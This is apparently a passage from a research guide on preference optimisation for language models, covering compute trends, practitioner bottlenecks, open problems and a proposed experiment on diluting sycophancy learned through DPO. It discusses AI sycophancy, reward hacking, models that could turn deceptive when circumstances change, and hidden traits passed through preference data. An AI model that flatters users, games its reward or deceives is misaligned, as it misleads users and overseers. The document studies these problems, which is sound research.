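OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish complete training recipes, so outsiders rely on partial information and estimates. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. Lambert, who reproduces these estimates, attributes the growth to long tasks, long contexts and the use of language models as graders. He also cites OpenAI's figure that monitoring models' reasoning adds about 20% to the cost of the monitored inference.

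These figures don't show how much compute goes to training on preferences, which could be a small part of the 55%. Lambert says the latest GPT models use multi-teacher distillation. He guesses that closed laboratories still use some human preference data but rely more on synthetic data. Outsiders don't know how many human comparisons these laboratories buy, how they weight preferences against checkable rewards, or whether any of them still uses DPO.

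### The evidence on practitioners' bottlenecks

No systematic survey or interview study of people who do preference tuning appears to exist. The nearest is *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which includes interviews with five people who build applications with language models, a different job. What we know about bottlenecks therefore comes from papers, technical reports and individual accounts, which overrepresent well-funded teams and problems that somebody solved. Several complaints recur:

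- **Finding good settings takes many runs.** *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) describes DPO as highly sensitive to its settings and unstable on maths data. Olmo 3's developers repeat each post-training stage with different settings because theory offers little guidance, especially for reinforcement learning. Timbers notes that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both change the randomness of sampling during training, but in opposite directions.
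- **Sampling is slow and complicated.** *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) names constant sampling and the need to train several models as the main computing burdens of RLHF. Interruptions can also bias the data. DeepSeek warns that restarting unfinished responses from scratch favours short ones, which are more likely to finish before the next interruption, so its system saves every token.
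- **Responses get longer.** Users of DPO report this, and so did NVIDIA with RLHF.
- **Training for one skill damages another.** NVIDIA found that reinforcement learning on a single type of task often caused damage elsewhere that further training couldn't repair.
- **Some failures appear only at full scale.** Challapally (2026), in *Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale*, makes this point from experience with Microsoft's Copilot agents. Small experiments may therefore miss the problems that cost large teams the most.

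Diagnosing a failed run is still largely manual, according to *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Experts look through training curves, logs and sample outputs, guess at the cause, change a setting and run the training again. The researchers inserted 16 kinds of fault into hundreds of small reinforcement learning runs on an arithmetic task, then built a tool to find and fix them. The tool scored 86 out of 100 at identifying the type of obvious faults and 42 for subtle ones, and its attempted repairs helped in 46% of cases. The faults were artificial, so the study can't show how often each occurs in real training.

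## Research problems open to newcomers

Researchers disagree about which problems in preference optimisation matter most, but few rank finding a better loss function near the top. Questions about data and measurement suit a newcomer better, since many can be answered with only a few hundred GPU-hours.

### What researchers call most pressing

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) published the best-known early list in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They grouped the problems by stage (human feedback, reward model and policy) and separated those that better RLHF could solve from those that need another approach.

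Several problems on the list have become easier since then. Reward models were hard and expensive to evaluate in 2023. Benchmarks have made evaluation cheap, though their scores are still poor predictors of reinforcement learning results. DPO and GRPO have made policies easier to train, and automatic checks have replaced human judgement for much of maths and code. The list classed reward hacking and the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function as fundamental problems, and both remain unsolved.

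Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, name reward hacking, computing costs and the collection of feedback at scale as the persistent challenges. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, gives a very different list of "vastly underexplored" questions:

- how to design the software that manages a model's context
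- how to shape a model's character, and how that affects safety and trust
- how to build open environments for reinforcement learning
- how to control the amount of reasoning a model does
- how the results of reinforcement learning scale with compute
- how systems of several models scale

Only the question about character is mainly about preferences. The list comes from a Cornell talk in which Lambert warns that complete, frontier-scale post-training is moving out of reach for most groups, much as pretraining had by early 2023. But he also sees "a lot of empty space" in the open literature on ideas that will matter in five or more years.

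*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* takes a mathematical approach to three questions: when a learned reward is close enough to the true one to be safe to maximise, which learning methods are guaranteed to get that close, and what happens when their assumptions about people are slightly wrong. Even measuring closeness is difficult. Adding 100 to every score changes the numbers a lot without changing which policies the reward function favours, while swapping scores of 0.01 and 0 between two responses barely changes the numbers but reverses which response it favours.

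The agenda rests on the view that experiments alone can't adequately assure the safety of very powerful AI. By the agenda's estimate, a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could take one to three years with more researchers, although it wouldn't address whether a trained model adopts the goal. This work needs almost no compute, so it suits someone with a strong mathematical background.

The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Improved Preference Optimization research guide*, written for newcomers, puts measurement first. It points out that a model could answer 100 test questions honestly and still become deceptive when circumstances change.

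These lists differ mainly on whether the field is held back by a lack of large-scale experiments, proofs or tests. Newcomers without a large cluster can contribute to proofs and tests, but will find it hard to study scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

### Five problems in order

The ranking below is for newcomers and uses three criteria: how much depends on the answer, whether a small group can afford the experiment, and whether success can be measured. An important problem can therefore rank last.

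1. **Hidden signals in synthetic pairs.** This ranks first because most open recipes use pairs written by models, the experiments are cheap, and researchers can test for the trait directly. It is still unclear when filtering works. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, removed the pairs it blamed for a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B and cut that behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78%. Similar filtering did nothing for Olmo 3's sycophancy.

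2. **The cause of the online advantage.** The answer would tell developers whether they need to pay for sampling, and small models with checkable maths answers are enough for a first test. It ranks second because sampling costs more than offline training and several causes are hard to separate. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that methods limited to samples from the starting policy can face an exponentially larger overhead than on-policy DPO. The proof supports coverage as one cause, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a separate preference model matters too.

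3. **Label validity.** Every method depends on the labels, and asking 100 people to judge 50 pairs twice would cost about $3,000 at 30 cents per judgement. It ranks third because consistency is easy to measure, but a consistent answer may still not reflect what the person wants.

4. **Reward models outside their training domain.** Many recipes depend on reward models, but benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the trained policy. A convincing study therefore has to train a policy with each reward model, which raises the cost, and it needs a trustworthy judge in the new domain.

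5. **Conflicting preferences.** This may matter most to the public, but it ranks last because researchers don't agree on what a fair outcome is. Good experiments also need many choices linked to the people who made them.

### What another loss function would have to show

Li compares the many variants of DPO to those of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. Researchers published hundreds of GAN variants as improvements, but most were no better than the original when tested under equal conditions.

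A new loss should therefore beat a well-tuned DPO by more than the variation between training runs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the true gain. To detect the gain 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, each method needs about

$$n = 2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. Li's paper states that five seeds are enough to detect a gain of one point. But DPO's scores in that experiment had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so a one-point gain would take about 81 runs per method and a three-point gain about nine. Testing many variants at once requires more.

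Even a reliable gain of one point would rarely change what developers do. A new loss function is worth publishing if it fixes a failure that better data, early stopping or a different beta can't fix, and the gain holds at two or more model sizes. One candidate failure is the transfer of sycophancy, which occurred under all seven direct methods that Blank and colleagues tested. A proof that explains when existing losses fail can be worth publishing without any gain.

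### Checkpoints, code and budgets

The Olmo and Tülu families are the most useful starting points because their developers released the SFT and DPO checkpoints along with the preference data. Goodfire found that DPO on Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. This is not the only unintended effect to study in these public data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) describes how Goodfire used Ai2's open releases to trace such behaviour.

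A researcher can also find strong test cases in older data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using a 1-billion-parameter model to score 740,000 pairs from the Tülu 2.5 dataset by how well they fit a prompt that asks for sycophancy. DPO on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did.

TRL and OpenRLHF are established training libraries. Li's framework, OXRL, runs 51 algorithms on shared code, so a researcher can add a method by writing only its loss function. vLLM generates responses quickly, and the Language Model Evaluation Harness runs standard benchmarks.

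Li's whole study took about 235 H100 GPU-hours, or about $705 at $3 an hour. Its roughly 240 runs, mostly on models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, averaged about one GPU-hour each. Online training costs more. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO cost 46 times as much as the offline methods and did slightly worse than the best of them.

Small studies can still influence large training recipes. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) dates the delta learning research to early 2025, and Olmo 3 used the method by November 2025.

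### A first project: diluting an unwanted trait

Suppose training on a developer's delta pairs makes a model sycophantic. How much would the sycophancy fall if the developer replaced a quarter of those pairs with pairs from two models that are as sycophantic as each other?

For preference data written by several models, Blank and colleagues suggest averaging the models' sycophancy rates separately for the chosen and rejected sides, weighting each model by its number of responses. They then take the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages, as they do for a single pair of models. They checked this rule on only two mixed datasets, so a project that varies the mixture would test it more thoroughly.

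The project would mix pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, whose rates are 13.6% and 0.6%, with pairs from OLMo 2 32B and 7B. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen pairs alone produced a student with a rate of 35%, and the OLMo pairs alone left it at 12%. The table assumes, for illustration, that both OLMo models have a rate of 10%. It compares the rule's predictions with a straight line, on which each pair contributes equally to the trait:

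| Share of Qwen pairs | Average rate, chosen side | Average rate, rejected side | Student's rate under the rule | Student's rate on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 25% | 10.9 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 11.8 | 5.3 | 17.9 | 23.5 |
| 75% | 12.7 | 3.0 | 22.8 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 13.6 | 0.6 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

The hypothesis is that dilution works better than the straight line predicts. Under the rule, replacing a quarter of the Qwen pairs removes about half of the extra sycophancy. The experiment has five steps:

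1. Measure the sycophancy rates of all four writers and replace the assumed 10% with the real figures.
2. Take 75,000 prompts from Olmo 3's delta pairs, which already include the Qwen responses, and generate the OLMo responses.
3. Build the five mixtures, choosing at random which prompts get which pair of writers. Keep the length differences within pairs similar for both pairs of writers.
4. Train the Olmo 3 7B SFT checkpoint with DPO on each mixture, using the published settings and five seeds per mixture.
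5. Challenge each student's correct answers with Blank and colleagues' 11 objections and record how often it switches to a wrong one.

**Controls.** Three extra runs on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed should make the student less sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reverses labels in the same way to test whether a judge's labels carry a hidden preference. Three runs with random labels on the half-and-half mixture measure the effect of training alone.

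The test also needs questions that the student first answers wrongly, followed by a correct objection, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. Mixing writers also weakens stylistic clues to the label, so the researcher should track a harmless trait such as the use of headings. If that trait also falls below its own straight line, dilution affects DPO in general and not only sycophancy.

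**Seeds.** Each seed should give the same order of prompts in all five mixtures, so that the researcher can compare matched runs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how a judge's scores pass on hidden traits, shows why matching matters. Random movement shared by both runs in a matched pair varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait's effect. The study used 8 to 28 pairs of runs per condition. A pilot should therefore measure the variation. If the standard deviation is two points, five seeds are enough for this experiment.

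The main comparison sets the average rate for the three mixed datasets against the average for the two unmixed ones. The straight line predicts no difference, while the rule predicts that the mixed average will be about five points lower. With five seeds and a standard deviation of two points, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.7 points either way. A difference near zero, with an interval that excludes a five-point drop, would refute the rule's prediction. If the two unmixed datasets give similar rates, the experiment hasn't tested the hypothesis.

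The 31 runs would take about 170 GPU-hours at the pretraining speed Olmo 3's developers reported. A small group's code will probably be slower, so a budget of 350 GPU-hours, or about $1,050 at Li's price, is safer. Using fewer pairs would save money but could hide the effect, since 10,000 delta pairs barely changed Olmo 3's sycophancy.

### What AI research agents change

AI agents can already do much of the work in such a project. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents from 35 laboratories that wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, mostly on open models of up to 14 billion parameters. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but they were not supposed to write code, debug or edit the papers.

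The agents checked each other's work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

The result of a single agent run also depends partly on luck. Papailiopoulos (2026) reports in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often stalled at very different scores, even with much more compute. Periodically starting several fresh conversations from the same files, then continuing with the best, scored 44% higher than picking the best of several independent runs on the same budget. A researcher who asks an agent to tune DPO and a new loss should therefore give both methods several attempts, because otherwise the comparison may only reflect which method got the luckier run.

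These results make routine comparisons of loss functions a weak choice for a first project, because an agent can run them with little help. A newcomer's time is better spent choosing a question and a valid measure. In the dilution project, an agent could write the training code and run the mixtures, but the researcher should first fix the test questions, the main comparison and the result that would refute the hypothesis. A second agent can then recompute the rates from the saved responses, and the researcher should read a sample of those responses before believing either agent's report.
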